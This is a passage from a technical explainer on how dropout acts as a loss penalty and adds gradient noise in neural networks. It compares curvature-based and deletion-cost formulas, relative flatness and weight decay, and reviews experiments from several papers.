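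Hayou and Ayed tested the formula on a 50-layer residual network with a survival probability of 0.8 and a simple regression task. Before training, L̄ was within 1.5% of the effective loss. After 160 passes through the data, L̄ made up about 12% of the effective loss, and most of the rest was the penalty. By then the formula's estimate of the effective loss was off by about 25%. They think the error is partly because, like Wei and colleagues, they left out the part of the curvature that can be negative.

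### The cost of deleting a part

A second-order formula uses only the slope and curvature of the loss at the current network, but dropping a part can take the network far from there. For small drop rates, we can derive a formula that does not assume a small change. Suppose training drops each of n parts independently with probability q and does not rescale the others. The chance that it drops nothing is (1 − q)ⁿ ≈ 1 − nq, and the chance that it drops only part j is about q. Dropping two or more parts has a probability of order q², which we can ignore when nq is small. If L₋ⱼ is the loss without part j, then

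L_eff ≈ (1 − nq)L + q Σ_j L₋ⱼ = L + q Σ_j (L₋ⱼ − L).

The penalty is the drop rate times the sum of the increases in loss from deleting each part on its own. With 50 blocks, a drop rate of 0.002 removes 0.1 blocks per step on average, and the formula is accurate unless removing two blocks at once raises the loss enormously. At a drop rate of 0.2, training removes ten blocks per step on average, so the effective loss depends on how well the network performs with many blocks missing at once.

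Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, obtain a closely related formula for DropConnect, where each part is a single weight and training multiplies the kept weights by 1/p. They prove what happens as the learning rate and drop rate both approach zero. The weights first reach the zero-loss set and then move slowly along it, in the direction that lowers

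Reg(w) = w·∇L(w) + Σ_j (L(w without w_j) − L(w)).

DropConnect therefore causes a drift along the zero-loss set, at least in this limit. The sum is again the total increase in loss from deleting each weight separately. The term w·∇L(w) comes from the rescaling. Since 1/p is about 1 + q, multiplying every weight by 1/p changes the loss by about q w·∇L(w). On the zero-loss set, the loss and its gradient are zero, so Reg(w) is the sum of the losses after deleting each weight. The drift leads toward networks that still fit the data well when any one weight is missing.

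Shalova and colleagues also show how deletion cost relates to curvature. To second order, the cost of deleting weight w_j is

−w_j ∂L/∂w_j + ½ w_j² ∂²L/∂w_j².

Summed over all weights, the slope terms cancel w·∇L(w), which leaves ½ Σ_j w_j² ∂²L/∂w_j². Multiplying the weights by Gaussian noise with a small variance, instead of dropping them, also gives this expression as the exact limit, because such noise rarely changes a weight by much.

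The second-order estimate equals the actual increase in loss from deleting a part if the loss is quadratic all the way from the part's current value to zero. This holds for squared error with dropout on the last hidden layer. Cross-entropy isn't quadratic, and the estimate can be very far off. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the right class a score s, so its loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), and a single part supplies the whole score.

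| | s = 1 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with the part | 0.313 | 0.00005 |
| Loss without the part | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Deletion cost | 0.380 | 0.693 |
| Second-order estimate of the cost | 0.367 | 0.0027 |

At a score of 1, the second-order estimate is within 4% of the true deletion cost. At a score of 10, it is about 250 times too small, because the loss is almost flat around the current network and rises only when the score gets much closer to zero. If two parts each supply a score of 5, instead of one part supplying all 10, the summed deletion cost falls from 0.693 to 0.013, but the second-order estimate falls only from 0.0027 to 0.0016. In a confident classifier, actually dropping parts can therefore favour backup parts much more strongly than the curvature formula implies.

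### Many small deletions in a deep network

In deep residual networks, Hayou and Ayed's scaling multiplies each block's correction by 1/√L, where L is the number of blocks. With 100 blocks, this factor is 0.1, so deleting any single block has only a small effect. But the effects add up. If 100 independent changes each have a variance of 0.01, their sum has a variance of 1.

A sum of many small independent changes tends toward a Gaussian distribution. Hayou and Ayed prove a version of this for the first-order change in a neuron's value, which is a weighted sum of the mask values. The proof needs three conditions:

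- The survival probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.
- No single layer dominates the sum.
- The average variance per layer approaches a finite limit as the network gets deeper.

They tested the prediction on a 100-layer network with an average survival probability of 0.7. For each input, they drew 200 masks and ran a standard test of whether the resulting values were Gaussian. The values looked Gaussian throughout training, but only after about 20 layers. They also found that the largest single layer's share of the sum shrank as the networks got deeper, as the second condition requires.

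This supports treating the deletion of one block as a small change, but dropping many blocks can still add up to a large one. The 50-layer network used the same scaling, and the second-order formula still missed about 25% of its effective loss. Standard residual networks lack the 1/√L factor, so the variance of the summed change generally grows with depth. The argument also doesn't cover shallow networks, or deep ones that rely heavily on a few layers.

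### What it means to lower the effective loss

Training with dropout lowers the effective loss over time, but the effective loss cannot fall below the ordinary loss of the full network if the loss is convex in the output, the output is linear in the mask values, and the mask preserves the mean. The last two conditions make the average output over masks equal to the full network's output.

To see why, suppose a mask changes the output from f to f + Δ. A convex function never falls below its tangent line, so

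ℓ(f + Δ) ≥ ℓ(f) + ℓ′(f)Δ.

Δ averages zero over masks, so averaging both sides gives L_eff ≥ L. This is Jensen's inequality, and it means the dropout penalty is never negative. Dropout on the last hidden layer meets the conditions with squared error or cross-entropy, as long as training multiplies the kept activations by 1/p.

The penalty can be negative when a condition fails. Suppose two units each contribute 1, the right answer is 1, p = 0.5, and there is no rescaling. The full network outputs 2, so its loss, defined as half the squared error, is 0.5. Half of the masks keep exactly one unit and give the right answer, and the rest give a loss of 0.5, so the effective loss is 0.25. The penalty can also be negative with rescaling if the masked value then passes through a nonlinear function. Suppose a unit with output 1 feeds a later unit that returns its input minus 1, or zero if this is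 negative. The full network outputs 0. With p = 0.5, rescaling doubles the first unit's output when it is kept, so the subnetworks output 1 or 0 with equal probability. If the right answer is 1, the ordinary loss is 0.5 and the effective loss is 0.25.

Lowering the effective loss can also raise the ordinary loss. With rescaling and p = 0.5, if a single unit contributes 1 and the target is 1, the ordinary loss is 0 and the effective loss is 0.5. Training shrinks the contribution to ½, which lowers the effective loss to 0.25 but raises the ordinary loss to 0.125. With n units contributing equally, the total output that minimises the effective loss is n/(n + 1), so the conflict between the two losses shrinks as n grows. That output is ⅔ for two units and 0.999 for a thousand.

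The training loss reported with dropout on estimates the effective loss, while the validation loss normally comes from the full network. The training loss can therefore be higher than the validation loss even if the full network fits the training data better than the validation data.

### A deterministic penalty for transformers

If dropout adds a penalty to the loss, one could leave out the random masks and add a penalty directly. *Explicit Dropout* (Agrawal, Oleksiienko and Iosifidis, 2026) does this for transformers. In an attention layer, each input position produces a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a position's query with the keys of all positions to determine how much of each value that position takes in. The paper derives separate penalties, each with an adjustable strength, for the queries, keys, values and feed-forward layers.

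They start from the average squared change in a layer's result when a random mask zeroes some of its inputs. This differs from the dropout penalty, which is a change in the loss. Their formula also leaves out part of the average. If m_j is the mask value of input x_j and v_j is the vector of weights that leads out of it, the average squared change in the value vector is

E‖Σ_j (1 − m_j) x_j v_j‖² = q²‖Σ_j x_j v_j‖² + q(1 − q) Σ_j x_j²‖v_j‖².

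The first term on the right comes from the average change and the second from the randomness of the masks. The published formula contains only the first term, because the derivation treats the two mask values in every product as independent, even when a mask value is multiplied by itself. With rescaling, dropout causes no average change in the value vector, so its penalty corresponds to the missing second term. The published penalty instead limits the overall size of the value vectors.

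Agrawal and colleagues compared their penalties with random dropout at a drop rate of 0.2 and ran every setting five times. The tasks were classifying images (CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100), detecting actions in videos (THUMOS14) and recognising music genres (GTZAN). For THUMOS14, they used features from two pretrained networks and measured mean average precision; for the other datasets, they measured accuracy.

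| Task | Best variant with random masks | Best variant with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.45 ± 0.41 | 86.38 ± 0.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.11 ± 1.23 | 56.81 ± 2.84 |
| THUMOS14, Kinetics features | 64.58 ± 0.33 | 64.68 ± 0.36 |
| THUMOS14, ActivityNet features | 55.87 ± 0.61 | 56.51 ± 0.37 |
| GTZAN | 85.00 ± 0.86 | 85.78 ± 0.65 |

The penalties did better on every task except CIFAR-100, but most of the gains are small compared with the variation between runs. The comparison also favours the penalties slightly, because each figure in the right column is the best of five variants, while each figure in the middle column is the best of three. In Agrawal and colleagues' results, the penalty on values reached 55.15% on CIFAR-100, below all three variants with random masks, although they describe it as especially beneficial there.

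They also tried a penalty that Arora and colleagues had derived for networks with one hidden layer. It penalises squared contributions, as the exact formula for the last hidden layer does. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 86.02% when they used the penalty only in the feed-forward layers, but fell to between 47% and 61% when they applied it to the queries, keys or values. A formula that is exact for a simple sum of contributions can fail badly in attention, which multiplies queries by keys and passes the result through a nonlinear function.

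These experiments do not isolate the effect of the dropout penalty, because the formulas differ from that penalty and removing the masks also removes the dropout noise. They also include no network trained without dropout or a penalty, so it is unclear how much either approach improved on ordinary training.

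## What kind of flatness the penalty rewards

The second-order formulas for the dropout penalty contain the curvature of the loss with respect to activations, but the flat-minima account is about curvature with respect to weights. Hayou and Ayed write, without proof, that flatness is "naturally inherited by the weights". Wei and colleagues more cautiously call the two kinds of curvature "closely related". The two are related exactly, but the relation leads to a different kind of flatness than the Hessian's trace or largest eigenvalue measures.

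### From activations to weights

Suppose a layer multiplies its input activations h_j by a weight matrix Z, so that its k-th output, before the activation function, is h′_k = Σ_j Z_kj h_j. Raising the weight Z_kj by a small amount ε raises h′_k by εh_j and leaves the layer's other outputs alone. The chain rule then gives

∂ℓ/∂Z_kj = h_j ∂ℓ/∂h′_k and ∂²ℓ/∂Z_kj² = h_j² ∂²ℓ/∂h′_k².

Wei and colleagues give the first equation, and differentiating it again gives the second. Summing the second equation over all the weights in Z gives those weights' contribution to the Hessian's trace, which is the squared length of the layer's input, Σ_j h_j², times the loss's summed curvature with respect to the layer's outputs, Σ_k ∂²ℓ/∂h′_k². If the loss has little curvature with respect to the outputs and the input is not too large, the loss also has little curvature with respect to the weights.

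This does not show that dropout makes the trace small. Dropout on the activations h_j penalises the curvature in h_j, which depends on the weights in Z as well as on the curvature in h′_k. If the activation function is ReLU, which returns its input when positive and zero otherwise, we can divide all the weights and biases that produce h′ by 10 and multiply the next layer's weights by 10 without changing the network's function or the penalty. But each h′_k is now ten times smaller, so the loss curves a hundred times more sharply in it, and Z's contribution to the trace is a hundred times larger.

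A more precise link comes from looking at what the mask does. Multiplying h_j by 1 + η_j has the same effect as multiplying every weight that leads out of unit j by 1 + η_j. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, state the general rule. If a matrix A changes a layer's input from φ to φ + Aφ, the output is the same as with the original input and the weights w + wA. In dropout, A is diagonal with the entries η_j. The second-order penalty for dropout on h, written in terms of weights, is therefore

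R ≈ (1 − p)/(2p) × Σ_j Σ_k Σ_l Z_kj Z_lj ∂²L/∂Z_kj∂Z_lj.

This penalty is on curvature in the weights, but unlike the trace of the Hessian, it multiplies each second derivative by the product of two weights.

The same reasoning applies to dropping whole layers. In the simple blocks that Hayou and Ayed analyse, the correction is a weight matrix W_l times the activated input, so multiplying the correction by a mask value is the same as multiplying all of W_l by it. Their penalty for a block therefore depends on how sharply the loss curves as W_l is scaled up or down, which is a single direction in weight space. A block of width 512 has 262,144 weights in its matrix, and so as many perpendicular directions. The loss could curve steeply in all the others without adding to this block's penalty. The claim that the weights inherit the flatness is thus weaker for structural dropout than for dropping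 single units or single weights, because there are fewer independent draws and each one perturbs the weights along only one direction.

### Sensitivity to proportional changes

The formula is simplest for DropConnect with Gaussian noise, which Shalova and colleagues analyse alongside the usual version with zeros. Each weight w_j becomes w_j(1 + η_j), where the η_j are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance σ². To second order, the loss becomes

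L(w) + Σ_j η_j w_j ∂L/∂w_j + ½ Σ_i Σ_j η_i η_j w_i w_j ∂²L/∂w_i∂w_j.

As with the formula for activations, the only added terms that survive averaging over the noise are those with i = j. Since η_j² averages σ², the penalty is

σ² × ½ Σ_j w_j² ∂²L/∂w_j².

The trace is the same sum without the factors ½ and w_j². It measures how much the loss rises on average when every weight changes by a similar absolute amount, such as 0.01, whereas the DropConnect penalty measures the average rise when every weight changes by a similar percentage. A change of 1% moves a weight of 10 by 0.1 and a weight of 0.1 by 0.001. A weight of 10 with a curvature of 0.01 therefore contributes as much to the penalty as a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100, although their contributions to the trace differ by a factor of 10,000.

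The penalty can also be written in terms of the logarithm of each weight's size, s_j = ln|w_j|, which turns a proportional change in w_j into a shift in s_j. At a perfect fit, where the gradient is zero, the second derivative of the loss with respect to s_j is w_j² ∂²L/∂w_j². The penalty is therefore σ²/2 times the trace of the Hessian in these logarithmic coordinates.

The two measures are comparable when the weights have similar sizes. If every weight had a size between 0.5 and 2, the sum with the factors w_j² would be between a quarter of the trace and four times the trace at any perfect fit. In real networks, though, many weights are close to zero, so their curvature counts fully in the trace but hardly at all in the penalty. The flatness account depends on a small penalty guaranteeing a small trace, and these weights break that guarantee, although a small trace does guarantee a small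 penalty as long as no weight is very large.

### One hidden unit

We now write the earlier two-weight network as f(x) = a·b·x, where b is the weight into its only hidden unit and a is the weight out of it. The training example is still x = 1 with the answer 1, so every pair with ab = 1 fits it perfectly. The loss is now half the squared error, ½(ab − 1)².

The trace of the Hessian is now a² + b², which is also the largest eigenvalue at a perfect fit. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) gives the general rule that, near a perfect fit with this loss, the trace is approximately the squared length of the output's gradient, averaged over the examples. Here the gradient is (b, a), so the rule also gives a² + b². It is exact for all a and b because the output is linear in each weight separately.

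With dropout on the hidden unit at p = 0.5, the penalty is ½(ab)².

| | (a, b) = (10, 0.1) | (a, b) = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0 | 0 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 100.01 | 2 |
| Dropout penalty | 0.5 | 0.5 |

One solution is fifty times sharper than the other, but the penalty is 0.5 at every perfect fit, so it doesn't favour any zero-loss solution over another. Gaussian DropConnect doesn't favour one either, because its penalty is σ²(ab)², which is σ² whenever ab = 1.

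We can also follow training from the sharp solution. Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, and here we apply it to the effective loss, which leaves out the dropout noise. The effective loss is ½(ab − 1)² + ½(ab)², a function of the product ab alone. Under gradient flow on any such function, a² − b² never changes. It starts at 100 − 0.01 = 99.99. The effective loss is lowest at ab = ½, where

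a² + b² = √(99.99² + 4 × ¼) ≈ 99.995.

Training therefore lowers the trace from 100.01 to 99.995, and the weights end up near (10, 0.05). When training starts from (1, 1), both weights shrink to 0.71 and the trace falls from 2 to 1. In both cases, the trace falls only because the output shrinks from 1 to ½. Restoring the output to 1 while keeping a² − b² fixed would restore the original trace.

### The rescaling objection

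*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) makes a general objection to explaining generalisation by flatness, based on the fact that solutions like (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) make identical predictions. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, multiplying the first layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the second layer's by α leaves every prediction unchanged. But it divides the second derivatives within the first layer by α² and multiplies those within the second layer by α². Those involving one weight from each layer stay the same.

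Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent one whose Hessian has as large a top eigenvalue and trace as we like. They also consider an older measure, the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays within a fixed margin. For these networks, that volume is infinite at every minimum where neither layer's weights are all zero, so it can't rank minima. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) still describes the dependence on rescaling as a critical limitation of the flat-minima hypothesis.

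The objection shows that a network can generalise well at a sharp minimum. Sharpness could still correlate with test error among the networks people actually train, since ordinary training may not end at such artificially rescaled solutions. But anyone who claims that a smaller trace causes better generalisation has to explain why the trace matters when rescaling can change it without changing any prediction.

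A proportional measure avoids the problem. Multiplying a weight by α multiplies w_j² by α² and divides the curvature in that direction by α², so the product w_j² ∂²L/∂w_j² stays the same.

For dropout on units, the invariance is exact and does not depend on a second-order approximation. Helmbold and Long (2016), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, proved it for ReLU networks of any depth. If we multiply each layer's weights by its own positive factor, with the product of the factors equal to 1, and adjust the biases to match, every subnetwork gives the same output as before, so the effective loss and the dropout penalty don't change. The effective loss therefore has no isolated minima, because every minimum belongs to a continuous family of rescaled networks with the same loss. Changing an input's unit of measurement, for example from minutes to seconds, also doesn't affect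 which functions dropout favours.

The dropout penalty is unchanged by the rescaling that turns (1, 1) into (10, 0.1), so it has the same value at both points. This is why the objection of Dinh and colleagues does not apply to it, and also why it does not lower the trace in the example with one hidden unit.

### Relative flatness

Petzka and colleagues designed a flatness measure with this kind of invariance. Let w be the weight matrix of one layer, let w_s be the row of weights that lead into its neuron s, and let H_ss′ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with one weight from row s and one from row s′. Relative flatness is

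κ = Σ_s Σ_s′ ⟨w_s, w_s′⟩ Tr(H_ss′),

where ⟨w_s, w_s′⟩ is the sum of the products of matching weights in the two rows. Despite the name, a smaller value means a flatter solution. In the example with one hidden unit, the relative flatness of the layer with weight a is a² × b², which is 1 at every perfect fit.

The measure is based on how much the loss changes under small perturbations of a layer's input features in any direction. The rule with the matrix A translates these perturbations into changes in the weights. Petzka and colleagues connect the measure to the generalisation gap under certain conditions, including that small changes to the features do not change the correct answer. *FAM* (2023) uses relative flatness as a penalty during training and describes it as a solution to the problem that Dinh and colleagues raised.

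Shalova and colleagues noticed that the Gaussian DropConnect penalty looks very similar. Written out in single weights, relative flatness is

κ = Σ_s Σ_s′ Σ_j Σ_j′ w_sj w_s′j ∂²L/∂w_sj′∂w_s′j′.

The DropConnect penalty keeps only the diagonal terms, those with s = s′ and j = j′, so it equals Σ_s Σ_j w_sj² ∂²L/∂w_sj² up to a constant factor. The second-order penalty for dropout on the layer's inputs keeps all the terms with j = j′, including those with s ≠ s′. For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, relative flatness has 16 terms, the input dropout penalty has 8 and the DropConnect penalty has 4.

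The missing terms change how the measure responds to rescaling an input. For ordinary least squares, where the model is a weighted sum of the inputs, relative flatness reduces to the usual ridge penalty, the sum of squared weights times a constant that depends on the data. Dropout on the inputs instead gives the sum over j of w_j² times the average of x_j². If we measure a length in millimetres instead of metres, the input grows by a factor of 1,000 and its weight shrinks by the same factor, which changes the ridge penalty but not the dropout penalty.

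Rotating the features means replacing them with perpendicular combinations of the same total length and adjusting the weights to match. This leaves relative flatness unchanged but affects dropout, which removes individual units and not arbitrary combinations of them. Rescaling individual weights leaves the diagonal form of relative flatness unchanged. Shalova and colleagues write that the same is true of the full form, but there the weights and the derivatives can belong to different inputs, so the factors cancel only if all the weights into a neuron change by the same factor.

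The dropout penalty therefore only partly resembles relative flatness, so results about relative flatness do not automatically apply to dropout. The difference matters even in a network with two hidden units.

### Two hidden units

Now let the network be f(x) = a₁b₁x + a₂b₂x, with the same training example and p = 0.5. For a perfect fit, the contributions a₁b₁ and a₂b₂ must sum to 1. The trace is the sum of all four squared weights, and the penalty is half the sum of the squared contributions.

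| (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂) | Contributions | Trace | Dropout penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (0, 0) | 1 and 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| (10, 0.1) and (0, 0) | 1 and 0 | 100.01 | 0.5 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, 0.71) | ½ and ½ | 2 | 0.25 |
| (10, 0.05) and (10, 0.05) | ½ and ½ | 200.005 | 0.25 |

The penalty depends only on the contributions, and as before, an even split halves it. The trace also depends on the balance between the two weights of each unit. Its minimum is 2 for both splits, because a² + b² is never less than 2|ab|. The penalty is lower for the last solution in the table than for the first, although the last is a hundred times sharper.

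Relative flatness does not favour the even split either. For the output layer, it is (a₁² + a₂²)(b₁² + b₂²), which is 1 in both the first and third rows. In this case, spreading the output evenly over the hidden units rotates the features, and rotations do not change relative flatness. The preference for an even split comes specifically from dropping units one at a time.

Mianjy and colleagues proved a general version of the even split for linear networks with one hidden layer, several inputs and several outputs. Wherever the effective loss is lowest, the product of the lengths of a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors is the same for every hidden unit. The theorem does not specify how each product divides into its two factors, which is the part that affects the trace.

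Mianjy and Arora found that in linear networks with more layers, the penalty consists of the ℓ₂-path regulariser and other terms that are also unaffected by rescaling. The path regulariser multiplies the weights along each path from an input to an output, squares each product and adds up the results. If one weight on a path doubles and the next one halves, the product stays the same.

### A theorem that the trace falls

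Zhang and Xu prove a result that seems to conflict with these examples. Their Theorem 2 states that the dropout penalty makes the trace fall, under these assumptions:

- The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and one output, and dropout acts on the hidden layer.
- The loss is half the squared error.
- Training follows gradient flow on the training loss plus the dropout penalty, so there is no dropout noise.
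- Training starts at a perfect fit where the gradient of the penalty is not zero.

Zhang and Xu prove that the time derivative of the trace is negative at the starting point. The gradient of the training loss is zero at a perfect fit, so the weights at first move straight down the gradient of the penalty. This shrinks each hidden unit's contribution by changing both its incoming and its outgoing weights. The trace is a sum of squared activations and squared outgoing weights, the latter multiplied by the squared length of the input, and Zhang and Xu show that these changes lower it.

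The example with one hidden unit satisfies all the assumptions, since ReLU makes no difference when b and x are positive, and the trace falls from 100.01 to 99.995. But the theorem does not distinguish between two ways the trace could fall. The network could move along the zero-loss set to a flatter perfect fit, or it could leave the set by shrinking its output. Only the first matches the idea that dropout selects a flatter solution from the many that fit the data. In this example, all of the fall comes from shrinking the output.

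Shalova and colleagues isolate the first in their analysis. When the drop rate is very small, the training loss pulls the weights back whenever the penalty pushes them off the zero-loss set, so only the part of the penalty's gradient that points along the set has a lasting effect. In the example with one hidden unit, that part is zero. With two hidden units, it is generally not zero, and the weights drift along the set in a way that makes the contributions more equal, but this doesn't necessarily lower the trace. For example, if training starts with a₁ = b₁, a₂ = b₂ and contributions of 0.9 and 0.1, the drift evens out the contributions while the trace stays at 2.

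The trace can even rise. Suppose the first unit has balanced weights (0.32, 0.32) and contributes 0.1, while the second has weights (3, 0.3) and contributes 0.9. The trace starts at 9.29. Each unit's a² − b² stays constant during the drift, so we can work out the trace at the end, when both units contribute ½.

| | Start | End of the drift along the zero-loss set | End of gradient flow on the effective loss, p = 0.5 |
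|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.33 and 0.33 |
| First unit's share of the trace | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Second unit's share of the trace | 9.09 | 8.97 | 8.93 |
| Trace | 9.29 | 9.97 | 9.60 |

The second unit's weights are so unequal that lowering its contribution barely reduces its share of the trace, while the first unit's share grows by much more. The trace also ends up higher under the gradient flow in Zhang and Xu's theorem (last column), even though the output shrinks to ⅔. The trace first falls to about 9.17 and then rises, which is consistent with the theorem because it covers only the first instant of training from a perfect fit.

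These examples show that the form of the penalty alone is not enough to establish that dropout leads to a smaller trace. That claim needs support from measurements or from an argument based on the noise. Because the examples are tiny and leave out the dropout noise, they do not show that dropout usually makes real networks sharper.

### Weight decay and the balance between layers

Practitioners often combine dropout with weight decay, the penalty λ‖w‖². In the examples above, the trace equals ‖w‖², so weight decay penalises it directly. Among the perfect fits with one hidden unit, the trace is smallest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the two weights have equal size.

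Weight decay also removes the obstacle that kept gradient flow near (10, 0.05), because it makes a² − b² shrink exponentially at the rate 4λ. With λ = 0.01 and no dropout, training from (10, 0.1) eventually reaches a = b = 0.99, with an output of 0.98 and a trace of 1.96. Adding dropout at p = 0.5 lowers the final output to 0.49 and the trace to 0.98, but the trace again falls only because the output is smaller.

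Helmbold and Long distinguish the two methods by the direction in which weights can change without changing the penalty. Dropout allows "vertical" rescaling between layers, whereas the weight decay penalty grows without limit as one layer is scaled up. Weight decay allows "horizontal" shifts of weight between hidden units. In the example with two hidden units, the smallest sum of squares is 2 whether one unit produces the whole output or both contribute. Used together, the two methods thus favour an even split between units and a balance between layers.

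The link between small weights, balance and flatness also holds for larger linear models. *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) reports a 2024 result on matrix factorisation with two factors, which amounts to training a linear network with one hidden layer. If one measures flatness by a scaled version of the trace, the flattest solutions are also the balanced ones and the ones with the smallest weights. So when a network trained with both dropout and weight decay has a small trace, the weight decay may be the cause. A fair test of dropout has to compare networks trained with the same weight decay, and ideally also use a measure of flatness that rescaling does not affect.

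## The noise from training one random subnetwork at a time

The dropout penalty does not depend on how a unit's contribution is divided between its incoming and outgoing weights, so it cannot correct the imbalance that makes a solution such as (10, 0.1) sharp. The dropout noise might correct it. The noise averages to zero over masks, but its effects may not cancel, because steps have a finite length and the loss is curved.

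### Averaging the gradient over several masks

To separate the effect of the noise from that of the penalty, Wei and colleagues drew k masks for each training example at every step and averaged the k gradients. Averaging leaves the effective loss unchanged but divides the covariance matrix of the noise by k. This matrix describes how strongly the noise varies in each direction of weight space. If only the penalty mattered, networks trained with different k would do equally well.

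They trained LSTMs with a drop rate of 0.4 on two text collections, Penn Treebank (about 890,000 words and symbols) and WikiText-2 (2.1 million).

| Training method | Validation perplexity, Penn Treebank | Validation perplexity, WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 122.16 | 144.12 |
| Dropout, 1 mask | 73.76 | 90.97 |
| Dropout, 8 masks | 83.82 | 95.91 |
| Dropout, 32 masks | 89.12 | 98.10 |

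Perplexity got worse as k grew. With 32 masks, which remove about 97% of the noise variance, dropout kept 68% of its improvement on Penn Treebank and 87% on WikiText-2. Most of the benefit therefore came from the penalty, and a smaller but substantial part from the noise.

Wei and colleagues then put the noise back. If Σ is the covariance of ordinary dropout noise, the difference between the gradients under two fresh masks has mean zero and covariance 2Σ. Multiplying this difference by √(½(1 − 1/k)) and adding it to the averaged gradient raises the total covariance from Σ/k back to Σ. With k = 4, this returned validation perplexity to its level under ordinary dropout on both collections.

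Gradient clipping prevents the experiment from completely isolating the effect of random movement. The training code shortened every gradient longer than 0.35, and noisy gradients tend to be longer, so reducing the noise can also change the average update.

The effect also depended on the dataset and the model. On WikiText-103, which has 103 million words and symbols, a transformer reached a perplexity of 23.39 with one mask, 23.13 with two and 23.14 with four. On a fifth of the data, the perplexities were 46.05, 46.07 and 47.40, so the noise helped slightly. A recurrent network trained on the full collection improved from 34.24 with one mask to 32.74 with four. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of data, although the transformer's drop rate of 0.1 also left less noise to remove than in the LSTM experiments.

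### Replacing dropout with two formulas

A stricter test is to remove the masks and imitate both of their effects. For the penalty, Wei and colleagues used their second-order formula. For the noise, they used a first-order approximation. If h_j is an activation and s_j is the slope of the loss in it, a mask changes the loss by about Σ_j η_j s_j h_j, where η_j is the relative change in the activation. The noise in the gradient is then approximately

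∇_w Σ_j η_j s_j h_j.

They drew each η_j as a random sign times √((1 − p)/p), which has the same variance as in dropout.

| Training method | Validation perplexity, Penn Treebank | Validation perplexity, WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dropout | 73.76 | 90.97 |
| Penalty formula only | 84.52 | 92.26 |
| Dropout with 8 masks, plus the noise formula | 74.49 | 90.87 |
| Both formulas, no dropout | 72.99 | 84.57 |

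The noise formula almost exactly made up for what was lost by averaging over eight masks. The two formulas together matched dropout on Penn Treebank and beat it by six points on WikiText-2, so they capture its main benefits without reproducing it exactly. The reported penalty coefficient is 0.4/0.6 = ⅔, twice the value that follows from the second-order expansion. This may be why the penalty formula alone did better than dropout with 32 masks.

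The form of the penalty mattered too. When Wei and colleagues weighted all outputs equally instead of by the curvature of the loss, their best perplexity on Penn Treebank was 108.76, close to the 112.04 they got with weight decay.

Structural dropout differs from node dropout in the number of terms in the noise formula, which has one for each independent draw. If a network has 50 droppable blocks and the whole minibatch shares a mask, the first-order noise at a given step can point in at most 50 independent directions, even with tens of millions of weights. These directions change as the weights change, and the first-order approximation is less reliable for whole blocks.

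### The learning-rate term

Zhang and Xu describe the effect of finite steps with an extra term in the loss. Write ε for the learning rate. Gradient descent on a loss L jumps from w to w − ε∇L. A smooth flow on the same loss ends up somewhere slightly different, because the gradient changes along the way. To second order, a flow on a modified loss L̃ for a time ε changes the weights by

−ε∇L̃ + (ε²/2)H∇L.

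Setting this equal to −ε∇L gives ∇L̃ = ∇L + (ε/2)H∇L, so the modified loss is L + (ε/4)‖∇L‖². Zhang and Xu apply this correction to the loss under each mask and average over masks. Besides the dropout penalty, this gives the term

(ε/4) E_m‖∇L(w; m)‖² = (ε/4)‖∇L_eff(w)‖² + (ε/4) Tr Σ.

At a minimum of the effective loss, only the second part remains, and it is proportional to the total variance of the noise. A single step, averaged over masks, follows only the gradient of the effective loss, so the effect this part describes builds up over many steps.

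We can check it on the earlier network with two hidden units, f(x) = a₁b₁x + a₂b₂x, by setting x = 1, the target output to 1 and p = 0.5. The effective loss is lowest when each unit contributes ⅓.

| Units kept | Output | Error | Derivative of the loss in the first contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4/3 | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| First only | ⅔ | −⅓ | −⅔ |
| Second only | ⅔ | −⅓ | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | −1 | 0 |

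The derivative, c, averages zero, but its square averages 2/9. One step changes a₁ to a₁ − εcb₁ and b₁ to b₁ − εca₁, which gives

new (a₁² − b₁²) = (1 − ε²c²) × old (a₁² − b₁²).

Gradient flow leaves this difference unchanged, but finite noisy steps shrink it by an average fraction of 2ε²/9 per step near this minimum. The same holds for the second unit. The learning-rate term is ε/18 times a₁² + b₁² + a₂² + b₂², the trace of the Hessian of the ordinary loss, and it predicts the same rate.

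In the earlier example where gradient flow ended at a trace of 9.60, the noise therefore slowly lowers the trace toward 1.33, its value when both units have balanced weights. At a learning rate of 0.001, the imbalance takes about three million steps to halve, while the contributions reach ⅓ within thousands of steps. Raising the learning rate tenfold makes the imbalance shrink about a hundred times faster.

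This does not happen in every network. With a single hidden unit and p = 0.5, the effective loss is lowest at an output of ½. At that point, the subnetwork that keeps the unit outputs exactly 1, and the one that drops it has a gradient of zero. The noise disappears, so any remaining imbalance stays.

Zhang and Xu tested the term on VGG-9, a convolutional network, with the first 1,000 images of CIFAR-10. In one set of runs, they trained with dropout at various learning rates ε. In the other, they fixed the learning rate at 0.005 and added (λ/4)‖∇L(w; m)‖² to the loss, with various values of λ. Test accuracy peaked at similar values of ε and λ, as the formula predicts.

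To test the penalty, Zhang and Xu trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on 1,000 MNIST images at a learning rate of 0.005. Dropout and the penalty without masks both gave test accuracy above 88%, compared with 79% for ordinary training, so most of the gain in this experiment did not require the noise. They conclude that the penalty also matters more than the learning-rate term for flatness.

### Noise that is larger in sharp directions

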